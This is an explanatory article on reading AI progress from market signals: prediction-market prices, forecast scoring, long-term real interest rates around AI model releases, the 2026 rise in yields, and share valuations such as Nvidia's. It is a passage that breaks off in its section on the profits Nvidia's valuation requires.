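# Market and forecasting signals about AI progress: how they work and how accurate they have been

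## What a market price or forecast can say about AI

Market and forecasting signals about AI are numbers that reflect people's expectations of the technology, such as bond yields, share prices, futures, odds on betting exchanges, published probabilities and investors' answers to surveys. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The company's model Claude had helped to find the proof. The same day, falling AI shares pulled the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, down 3.7%, and the chip maker Nvidia lost 13.8%, as Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*.

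A share price can fall while the technology improves. Troise and Veiga attribute this fall mainly to doubts about heavy spending and high valuations, and to election wins by candidates who want to slow the building of data centres. Their explanation does not depend on how good the models are.

### How trading turns scattered knowledge into a price

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) starts from the observation that the knowledge an economy uses is never all in one place. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users economise on it. Hardly any of them know which happened, and they don't need to, because the higher price is enough to act on.

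People can respond to a price without knowing what moved it, but this also makes it hard to infer the cause from the price. Tin becomes more expensive whether someone finds a new use for it or a mine closes, and you can't tell which happened from the rise alone. The same is true of any price that partly reflects AI.

The mechanism is easiest to see with an event contract, which pays a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Exchanges for such contracts are prediction markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out how many contracts a moderately cautious trader (one with logarithmic utility, for whom each extra dollar matters less as wealth grows) would want. For a trader with wealth *y*, who gives the event probability *q* when the contract costs π, the answer is

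*x* = *y*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π)).

The trader buys if *q*, their probability for the event, is above the price and sells if it is below, and trades more when the gap is wider or they have more money. The price settles where purchases equal sales, which is at the average belief weighted by wealth. Say one trader has $300 and thinks the event 70% likely, while another has $100 and thinks it 30% likely. The price settles at 60 cents, where the richer trader wants to buy 125 contracts and the poorer one wants to sell 125. Weighting by wealth may improve the forecast if people with a record of good judgement tend to get richer.

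The efficient market hypothesis, the strongest version of this idea, holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market. Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist who coined the term, puts it more carefully in his autobiographical essay *My Life in Finance*. He says that returns will differ from what investors require for waiting and for bearing risk, but that nobody can predict the difference from past information. Prices in an efficient market can therefore prove wrong in hindsight. They may not reflect a coming breakthrough at all if nobody could have predicted it from what people knew at the time.

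In support of the hypothesis, Fama's dissertation found that the average correlation between one day's price change and the next day's was only 0.03 for the thirty Dow Jones shares. Shiller (2014) recounts this result in *Speculative Asset Prices* but thinks it is weak evidence, because daily changes would look nearly as random if fashions drove share prices and took years to fade. Shiller's own tests compared prices with the dividends that companies later paid, discounted at a constant rate, and found that prices had swung far more than news about dividends could explain.

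Defenders of market efficiency can reply that the discount rate (the yearly rate at which investors mark down money they expect to receive later) may vary. Any test of whether a price is wrong also tests the model used to calculate the right price, which is known as the joint hypothesis problem. In *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama tells Walker that nobody can ask whether prices reflect all information without first taking a stance on what they should be.

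The problem is large in practice. Take a share that will pay $5 next year, with payments growing 4% a year forever. Its value is next year's payment divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which gives $100 at a discount rate of 9% and $167 at 7%. If the share trades at $167, an analyst who uses 9% will call it far too expensive and one who uses 7% will call it fair, and nobody can tell from the price alone which of them is right. AI companies are close to the worst case because their profits lie mostly in the future.

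### Four things behind an AI-related price

A share price reflects the present value of a company's future cash flows, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain using Alphabet, Google's parent, as their example. The cash flows from AI depend on how capable the models are, how many customers adopt them and how much those customers pay, and how much of that revenue the company keeps as profit after rivals cut prices and suppliers take their share. The present value also depends on the discount rate investors apply, which is the interest rate on secure government bonds plus an addition for risk.

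An AI firm's share price can fall even when AI improves and customers spend more on it, as some invented figures show. Investors expect customers to spend $1,000 billion a year on AI and one firm to keep a tenth of that as profit. If the discount rate exceeds the growth rate by five percentage points, the firm is worth $100 billion divided by 0.05, or $2,000 billion. A better generation of models then raises expected spending to $1,200 billion, but rivals have equally good models, and the firm's expected share drops to 7%. Its expected yearly profit falls to $84 billion and its value falls 16%, to $1,680 billion. The firm's value can also fall without any change in AI. If the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate widened from five points to six, the original $2,000 billion would shrink by a sixth.

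People who bet on AI through shares know that AI progress may not turn into profits for the companies they own. A commenter on the forum post *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* expected semiconductor shares to soar if AI transformed the economy soon and went well, but was very unsure how much of the value listed chip companies could capture. AI adoption can also be held back for reasons unrelated to software. When technology shares slumped on 5 November 2026, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could endanger about 30% of the data-centre capacity due in America in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

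Bond prices are simpler to interpret than share prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) starts from the standard formula in which an asset's price is the expected value of its payment multiplied by a discount factor, which is how much a unit of later consumption is worth today. Only the discount factor can move the price of a safe bond that keeps pace with inflation, because the bond's payment is known. A share's payments are uncertain, so changes in expected payments can move its price too.

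Share prices on 20 November show how hard it can be to tell why a market moved. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell that day from 5.04% to 4.93%, which by itself would have raised share prices. So investors either expected lower profits or demanded more for bearing risk, and nobody can tell which from the share prices alone.

The table lists what each signal depends on. A chip-rental future is a contract that pays out based on the price of renting AI chips at a later date.

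| Signal | Technical capability | Adoption and revenue | Profit a firm keeps | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term bond yield | Only through growth or danger for the whole economy | Only through economy-wide growth | No | Yes, directly |
| Share price | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-rental future | Indirectly, through demand for computing | Yes, along with the supply of chips | Very little | Very little |
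| Event contract | Yes, if it names a test score or a proof | Yes, if it names sales or users | Yes, if it names a firm's profit or value | Slightly, while money waits for the payout |
| Survey | Yes, if the question asks | Yes, if the question asks | Yes, if the question asks | Only if the question asks |

Inferring expectations about AI from bond yields doesn't require guessing which firm will win, but yields also respond to everything else that affects the economy, from inflation to wars. Event contracts and surveys can isolate a single link in the chain from AI capability to economic effects. This makes them better suited to measuring expectations about capability itself, provided the questions are well written.

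### Why a price is not quite a probability

An event contract that costs 18 cents looks like an 18% chance. It might be a 10% chance of something people dread.

The reason is that a dollar matters more to people in hard times. In the model of Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2016), in *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers*, the probability implied by prices weights each outcome by what an extra dollar would be worth to households if it came about. Suppose people see a 10% chance of an AI-driven slump in which an extra dollar would be worth twice its usual value to them. The slump gets a weight of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and everything else a weight of 0.9, so a contract on the slump costs 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18 cents. A 10% chance of a boom in which the extra dollar is worth only half as much would cost about 5 cents. (Both sums leave interest aside.)

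Such a price differs from the plain expected payout because of a risk premium, which is the extra return investors demand for a risky asset, or the return they give up for one that pays out when they most need money. Feldman and colleagues think policymakers should use the weighted figures because they reflect how much each outcome would hurt. Anyone who only wants to know what will happen has to remove the weighting, which takes another model.

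The price of a contract that pays out on human extinction would not show how likely extinction is. Andrews and Farboodi point out that investors presumably place no value on payouts that would arrive after extinction, so the contract would be worth nothing to its buyer, whatever the probability.

The distortion is usually small for questions about less consequential events. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract, so nobody buys it as insurance. That assumption is reasonable for a model's test score but not for a collapse in employment. They find that the price typically stays within one percentage point of the average belief when the assumption holds and traders' beliefs span about ten points, even if traders are somewhat more or less cautious than in the basic formula.

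The economist Charles Manski showed that a market price can be far from the average of traders' beliefs. In his model, traders care only about expected winnings, so each of them stakes everything. At a price of 33 cents, the same money covers twice as many contracts for a buyer as for a seller, so the market balances only if there are two sellers for every buyer. Two thirds of the traders must then think the event is less than 33% likely, which puts the price at the 67th percentile of their beliefs. Real traders are more careful, and I don't think Manski's argument matters much for contracts near 50 cents.

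 The gaps widen as prices approach zero or one, which is where many questions about spectacular AI events sit.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) treats the price of an event contract as a discounted probability, because the buyer's money stays locked up until the exchange pays out. If that money could earn 5% elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year should cost about 95 cents. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) gives other reasons a price can differ from a probability, including trading fees, gaps between buying and selling prices, and stale quotes.

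### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus avoid these problems by collecting stated probabilities without trading. But judging a platform's forecast or a market price requires checking it against events, and one event is rarely enough. Low odds on a Riemann proof in 2026 could have been a sensible forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 10% chance, good calibration would mean that about two of them happen. If eight happen, the rate was 40% and the forecasts were far too low. If the events were independent and each really had a 10% chance, eight or more would happen about once in 2,400 such sets. But questions about AI are seldom independent. A single surprise about the speed of progress can decide many of them at once, so eight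 misses may result from one mistake.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, each of the eight events that happened adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and each of the twelve that did not adds 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 6.6, and dividing by twenty gives a score of 0.33. The confident forecaster therefore did worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, who always scores 0.5² = 0.25.

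Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof that the score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. They also split the score into three standard parts. For the twenty events, the events' own uncertainty contributes 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6) and poor calibration contributes 0.09 (0.3²). The third part, resolution, rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and it is zero here because every event got the same 10% forecast. A forecaster who said 40% each time would have had perfect calibration and a score of 0.24, barely better than the know-nothing forecaster's, but would not have helped identify which eight events would happen.

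Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others. A study of the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket by the magazine Asterisk (2026) addressed this by following similar markets on the same exchange over time.

### What people mean by a bubble

On one definition, a bubble is a period in which prices exceed what expected future payments can justify. This definition is the relevant one for asking whether investors have misjudged AI's earnings. Applying it raises the joint hypothesis problem, because it requires an assumption about what price the expected payments justify.

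Another definition of a bubble depends only on the path of prices, which must rise steeply and then crash. Fama's version is an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this on American industries in *Bubbles for Fama*. They found 40 cases since 1928 in which an industry's shares had returned more than 100% in two years, both outright and relative to the market, and they counted a fall of at least 40% within the next two years as a crash. Average returns after the run-ups were about the same as the market's, which supports Fama. But 21 of the 40 industries crashed, a much higher rate than after milder rises, so a steep run-up did signal a greater risk of a crash even though it did not predict below-market returns on average.

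Shiller uses "bubble" differently again, to mean a social epidemic in which news of rising prices draws in more buyers, partly through envy of those who got in early. A bubble in this sense does not have to end in a sudden burst. Shiller notes that the booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all reinflated before long.

Whether AI shares were in a bubble can depend on how "bubble" is defined. If they double and then lose half their value in 2027, they meet the definition based on a run-up and crash. But if the companies go on to earn more over the next twenty years than investors had expected at the peak, the peak price may have been fair, or even too low, when judged by future payments.

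## Long-term interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

The yield on a safe bond depends on how much people value later money compared with money now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that transformative AI would change this so much that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) can be used to forecast it. They define transformative AI as technology that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

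### Why the prospect of riches or extinction raises interest rates

Suppose somebody earns $50,000 now and is sure of earning $500,000 in ten years. An extra $1,000 would help them far more today than it would then, so they have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If most people are in this position, many want to borrow and few want to lend, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. People who expect to be dead in ten years don't have much reason to save either, especially if they expect to leave no heirs. Both expectations therefore push real rates up. This helps when using rates to forecast powerful AI, because people who expect it soon often disagree about whether it will make everyone rich or kill everyone.

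Economists write the growth part as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate per year and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Rho (ρ) is impatience, the rate at which people discount later enjoyment just because it comes later. Gamma (γ) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

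The rule comes from comparing a dollar today with a dollar saved for a year. The saved dollar grows to 1 + *r* dollars, but the saver values each of those less than a dollar today, by ρ because of impatience and by about γ*g* because the saver will be richer. People save more if the interest more than makes up for this loss and less if it falls short, until *r* equals ρ + γ*g*.

Extinction risk and uncertainty about growth add two more terms:

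*r* = ρ + *h* + γ*g* − ½γ²*v*

The variable *h* is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, and *v* is the variance of growth, which measures how unsure people are about it. Chow and colleagues count *h* as part of ρ and write 1/σ for γ. The last term assumes that growth follows a bell curve. A yearly extinction risk of 2% raises the rate by about two percentage points, whatever γ is. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save as a precaution, since an extra dollar is worth most if things go badly.

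With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have had. Growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%, which Chow and colleagues call unprecedented. In milder cases, the uncertainty term can matter a lot. If γ is 2 and AI news raises expected growth by one point, that alone would add two points to the rate. But if the same news also makes people much less sure about growth, so that its standard deviation rises from 2% to 10%, the uncertainty term lowers the rate by 1.9 points, and the rate barely changes.

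The result doesn't depend on everyone being alike. If people can't insure themselves against losing a job or falling ill, they save more and interest rates are lower overall, but in the standard version of that model an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by γ points. Chow and colleagues list exceptions. If people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, growth that lifts everybody equally gives nobody a reason to save less. The same holds if growth keeps bringing new products that people want as badly as the old ones, so that an extra dollar is worth as much to them as they get richer. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

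### Evidence from past growth and past rates

The theory is awkward to test because the relationship reverses in the short run, when a central bank that sets its rate too high slows growth. Chow and colleagues therefore use rates on bonds with at least ten years to run. They also avoid the usual method of calculating real rates, which estimates expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023 American inflation was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead, so that method would have overstated expected inflation by a percentage point. Yields on inflation-linked bonds are already real because the bonds' payments rise with prices.

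In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real yields have tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. This evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests, because the series start between 1985 and 1999 and contain only a few separate decades. Many of the data points therefore overlap. For example, the ten years after 2005 share nine years with the ten years after 2006.

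A larger test uses growth forecasts for up to 89 countries from surveys of professional forecasters. Where forecasters expected one point more GDP growth a year over the next decade, ten-year inflation-linked yields were 0.60 points higher on average. The test also includes twelve comparisons of changes in expected growth and real rates, over periods ranging from the gap between surveys to five years. In these, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in real rates of between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. That average is an estimate of γ if nothing else affected both expected growth and real rates. Taken literally, it means that a jump from 1% to 30% growth would raise real rates by about 15 points rather than 29.

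However, growth expectations explained at most a tenth of the variation in these changes. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version of the paper similarly, saying that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and realised growth, though earlier studies using shorter-term rates or other inflation measures found a weak or even negative relationship.

The evidence on extinction is more indirect. Nobody has data on it, so Chow and colleagues cite studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, national saving also tended to be somewhat lower where more people feared nuclear war. These results support the idea that people invest less in a future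 they may not see, but they don't show how far interest rates would move if everybody felt that way at once.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in an online post in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The joint hypothesis problem from the previous section leaves a third possibility, that the formula is wrong about how investors would behave.

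Halperin still held much the same view three years later. In a Mercatus Center interview on 31 March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within its historical range. He took this as evidence against growth soon reaching 30% or even 10% a year. He conceded that 5% growth, which would be astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

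### How much probability a low yield can rule out

Investors might think explosive growth is fairly likely but not certain, and a bond's price can be used to calculate how a given probability should affect yields. A bond that makes a single payment after 30 years, worth $1,000 in today's money, costs $549 at a real yield of 2% with continuous compounding. If *p* is the probability that explosive growth or extinction comes before the payment, the bond keeps its usual value only with probability 1 − *p*, because after extinction nobody collects the money, and after explosive growth people are so rich that $1,000 hardly matters to them.

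If *p* is 20%, investors will pay 80% of $549, or $439. A bond that costs $439 and pays $1,000 after 30 years yields 2.74%, so the yield rises by 0.74 percentage points. In general, the yield rises by −ln(1 − *p*)/30, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a ten-year bond, the divisor is 10 instead of 30.

| Probability before the bond pays | Rise in 30-year yield | Rise in 10-year yield |
|---|---|---|
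| 5% | 0.17 points | 0.51 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points | 1.05 points |
| 20% | 0.74 points | 2.23 points |
| 50% | 2.31 points | 6.93 points |

These numbers are small for the 30-year bond. Real yields have moved by more than 0.74 points many times for reasons unrelated to AI, so the 30-year yield could reflect a one-in-five chance of transformative AI without anyone being able to tell.

The probability of transformative AI by 2056 implied by Halperin's 2.75% yield for March 2026 depends almost entirely on what the yield would have been without AI. If it would have been 2%, the remaining 0.75 points imply a probability of 20%. If it would have been 1%, the probability is 41%, and at 0% it is 56%. The yield was therefore strong evidence that investors did not think transformative AI nearly certain by 2056, but it was consistent with their giving it a one in three chance.

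Shorter-term bonds are more informative about shorter horizons. The ten-year US real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. On these assumptions, even if the rate would have been zero without any prospect of explosive growth or extinction, investors can't have put more than about a 15% chance on one of them happening by the end of 2032. People who thought at the time that one of these outcomes was likely within ten years disagreed with the market.

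Assuming that the bond is worthless after explosive growth simplifies the calculation but overstates the effect if γ is low. If growth were 30% a year for the last ten years of the bond's life, people would end up about 12 times richer than with 1% growth. With γ = 1, the payment would then matter about a twelfth as much as usual, or almost nothing. With γ = 0.53, Chow and colleagues' average estimate, it would still matter about a quarter as much, and a 20% chance of such growth would raise the 30-year yield by only 0.53 percentage points.

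### What yields did when companies released new models

Andrews and Farboodi tried to avoid having to know the normal yield by looking at how yields change when investors learn something new about AI. If AI news makes investors expect faster growth or more danger, long-term yields should rise on average when a company releases an important model.

Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds fell around AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks, with the largest movements at longer maturities. They interpret this as a sign that investors had come to expect slower consumption growth, or had become less worried about extinction (or less hopeful about an end to scarcity), or both. The paper first circulated in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*, and these results are from the version that the National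 Bureau of Economic Research issued.

The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Thirteen fall in 2023 and 2024 and sixteen in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi track yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after. They start before the release because outsiders often know about a model before the public does. For example, the evaluation group METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week early. At some maturities, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for the whole six weeks after the release. Much of the fall began 10 to 15 days before the release.

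The sample has only thirty dates, and many other things moved bonds in those years. To see how often chance would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. In a second test, they kept the real dates and shifted the series of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs data from well after the last release, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025. The table gives the resulting *p*-values for ordinary government bonds. A *p*-value is the probability of a movement at least this extreme if releases had no effect, and is unrelated to the *p* in the bond example.

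| Maturity | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 5 years | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 10 years | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 20 years | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 30 years | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With so many maturities tested, some will look significant by luck. Corrected for this, the 15-day result has a *p*-value of 0.039 with random dates and 0.080 with shifted yields. For the 30-day window, the *p*-values are 0.132 and 0.150, so the releases taken together provide fairly weak evidence that yields fell over the full six weeks on either side.

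The result is stronger when the releases are split by the kind of news they brought. Andrews and Farboodi used a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about when the first general AI system would arrive. The median forecast moved closer around 17 of the releases, which counts as good news about the speed of progress, and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases, with corrected *p*-values using random dates of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows, and moved little around the other 13. The good-news falls were similar in size across most maturities of ordinary government bonds, while inflation-linked yields fell most at short maturities. In the 2025 version, by contrast, the movements were mainly at long maturities.

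Leaving out any single date changes the results little, even the date of GPT-4's release, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Leaving out two or three can make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. One date in the list looks wrong. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) changed the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024 after checking Google's records.

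In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because γ multiplies growth in the interest-rate formula but not extinction risk. Multiplied by 30 releases, these become 1.47 and 2.93 points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress led investors to lower their growth expectations by about 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large, and the 2026 version of their paper gives much more space to other explanations.

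The bond price movements at least rule out the possibility that only the chance of an extreme outcome changed. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone should not change the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, that ratio moved at maturities of nine years and longer, in a direction that suggests lower expected inflation.

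### Who gains from AI and who trades on it

The fall in yields is easier to understand if AI makes the economy grow but most people don't share in the gains. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's account of the mechanism, wealth shifts towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and live mainly on wages. If they expect AI to make their work less valuable, they save more because they expect to be poorer.

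This is a serious problem for the bond forecast, because 11% growth is a huge acceleration and in Maresca's model the yield would not reflect it. But his earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), finds that interest rates could rise sharply well before any breakthrough. In that model, households compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives, and accept low returns from productive capital because the wealth itself will be valuable later. Expectations of transformative AI can therefore lower or raise rates in Maresca's models, depending on how people expect to share in the gains.

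Good AI news could also lower yields for other reasons. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, they may put more money into safe bonds. AI-driven growth could also raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this explanation because the price of insurance against an American default showed no matching pattern. They also report a finding by the economist Daniel Björkegren that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and fall around releases of closed ones. This would fit the explanation based on unequal gains if investors think open models spread the benefits more widely, but the evidence is only suggestive.

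Another objection is that hardly anyone can profit from knowing that the market is wrong. An investor who expects transformative AI in 20 years could bet against long-term bonds, but has little reason to. The bet would tie up money for decades, and by the time it paid off, the investor would be either dead or too rich for the winnings to matter.

One answer is that these investors can profit before the AI arrives if other investors come to share their view. If the real yield on a 30-year bond rises from 2% to 3% soon after they bet against it, the bond loses 26% of its price, and they can take the profit and spend it. But nobody knows when other investors will change their minds, and if the yield falls to 1% in the meantime, the bond gains 35%, which might force them to close the bet at a loss. Specialists in AI may therefore have little influence on long yields until their view is already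 becoming common. Chow and colleagues reply to a related worry, that ordinary people don't plan for such things, by pointing to models in which households are short-sighted but financial markets are forward-looking. That reply works only if investors who are willing to hold the position have enough money.

Even if investors trade on their expectations, converting a yield into a growth forecast requires a value for γ, and economists disagree about it widely. Chow and colleagues say that researchers usually choose values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5, and they cite a study of British mortgages that implies 10. If γ is 0.5, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% adds 1.5 points to real rates. If γ is 5, it adds 15 points. At the low end, even a historic boom would be easy to mistake for ordinary movements in the bond market. (The extinction part of the argument doesn't have this weakness,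 since γ doesn't affect it.)

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that "economic growth" can mean different things. What matters for interest rates is whether an extra dollar will be worth less to people later, and even enormous GDP growth might not determine that.

### Why real rates rose in 2026

Chow and colleagues accept that many other things affect interest rates, including ageing populations and longer retirements, but argue that transformative AI would be a large enough shock to outweigh them. This is convincing if investors are nearly sure of 30% growth, but much less so if they see only a 20% chance of it. That chance would add just 0.74 percentage points to a 30-year yield, which is less than the rise of roughly one point in long-term real rates in 2026.

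If expectations of explosive growth or extinction explained the whole rise, the bond formula would put the probability of either within 30 years at 26%, assuming it started at zero. But many other things could also explain the rise. *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High* (Baker, 2026) reports that the yield on ordinary 30-year US government bonds had reached 5.4% by 25 September, the highest since July 2003.

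Fear of inflation was a common explanation for the rise in yields. National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) attributed the August fall in bond prices to worries that geopolitical turmoil would make economies more prone to supply shocks and rising prices. This can explain the rise in ordinary yields, but Baker points out that yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose holders are protected against inflation, rose almost in tandem. Inflation could still have raised real yields indirectly if investors expected central banks to respond with high interest rates for years.

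Baker thinks government deficits are a more plausible cause, along with data-centre borrowing and the unpredictability of American policy. The war on Iran was expensive, and President Trump asked for a military budget of $1.5 trillion, which Baker puts at nearly 5% of GDP and $600 billion above the last one under President Biden. In an older study cited by Christensen and Rudebusch, the economist Thomas Laubach estimated that each percentage point of GDP added to the projected deficit raises long-term real rates by about a quarter of a point. The additional $600 billion is about 2% of GDP, so if Congress borrowed all of it and investors expected this to continue, it would account for about half a point, or half of the 2026 rise.

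The deficit explanation fits recent data less well. Estimates of r∗, the real interest rate that will prevail once temporary disturbances have passed, rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025. To find out why, Christensen and Rudebusch took four daily estimates of r∗ from bond prices and added up the changes within three-day windows around 52 pieces of news about the American budget. These windows accounted for only about 20% of the rise, even though the list of events was deliberately broad.

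They did the same for 26 AI release dates, and r∗ fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows. This evidence suggests that AI news lowered real rates while something else raised them. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Federal Reserve meetings didn't explain the rise either, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle. Their data end in September 2025, so they can't say whether investors changed their minds about AI in 2026. Three-day windows would also miss an opinion that formed gradually as people used the models at work.

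Borrowing by technology companies is the explanation for the rise in interest rates that gained the most support during 2026. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs had reached their highest in more than a decade across major economies as both AI companies and governments sold more bonds. By October, Kiplinger was telling investors in *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* that borrowing for data centres was driving up interest rates. Halperin had already called this probable in March, citing Meta's bond sale of about $27 billion as an example. The rise was international, which counts against explanations that rely only on the US government.

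If this account is right, AI raised real rates by increasing companies' demand for money today. Investors will lend to a data-centre company if they expect it to repay them, even if they don't expect 30% growth or any change in how rich people will be in 2056. This effect would last as long as the construction does, and rates could fall again even if the technology kept improving.

The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used the sell-off in AI shares in early November to test whether data-centre borrowing had been holding yields up. Investors were worried about tighter rules on data centres, so if that borrowing had been holding yields up, yields should have fallen. They barely moved, and Brooks concluded that investors were demanding extra interest because of growing public debt. He adds that companies were borrowing much less, relative to the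 economy, than during the technology boom around 2000. The result counts equally against the idea that hopes of AI-driven growth had pushed yields up. But the test covers only one week. When AI shares fell sharply again on 20 November, the ten-year yield did fall, by 0.11 percentage points, though investors moving into safe assets could have caused that under any of these explanations.

Faster growth from AI could itself raise real interest rates. *What next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2025) identified rising government debt and an AI productivity boom as the two forces most likely to push real rates up after decades of decline. In a newspaper column, the economist Tyler Cowen made what he called a bold prediction, that a true AI boom would raise real rates "for a considerable period of time". The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr modestly raised his estimate of r∗, the neutral real rate, because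 of higher productivity. By contrast, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower real rates for some time.

All of these people could be partly right. If larger deficits accounted for half a percentage point of the 2026 rise, the other half point would correspond to a 14% chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years, or, with γ = 1, to half a point more yearly growth. Data-centre borrowing could also account for all of it.

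## What AI share prices measure and how they react to AI news

A rise in interest rates like the one in 2026 also pulls share prices down. Written as an equation, the rule for valuing a share whose payments grow steadily is

*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

Here *D* is next year's payment, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the expected yearly growth of payments. The formula adds up an endless series of payments. Next year's payment is worth *D*/(1 + *r*) today, and each later payment is worth (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*) times the one before it. The total is finite only if *r* is larger than *g*.

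If *D* is $4, *r* is 8% and *g* is 6%, the price is 4/0.02, or $200. If *r* rises to 9%, the price drops to $133, even though expected dividends have not changed. A fall in expected growth from 6% to 5%, with *r* still at 8%, would have the same effect.

The first ten years of payments account for only 17% of the $200, and half comes from payments more than 37 years away. A small change in investors' beliefs about the 2060s can therefore move an AI company's share price more than next year's sales do.

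### The profits that Nvidia's valuation requires

The formula also works in reverse, giving the profits that a valuation requires. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, losing more than $2.5 trillion in value. The company was therefore worth about $5.3 trillion at the peak and $2.8 trillion after the fall. It earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, it would earn about $261 billion a year.

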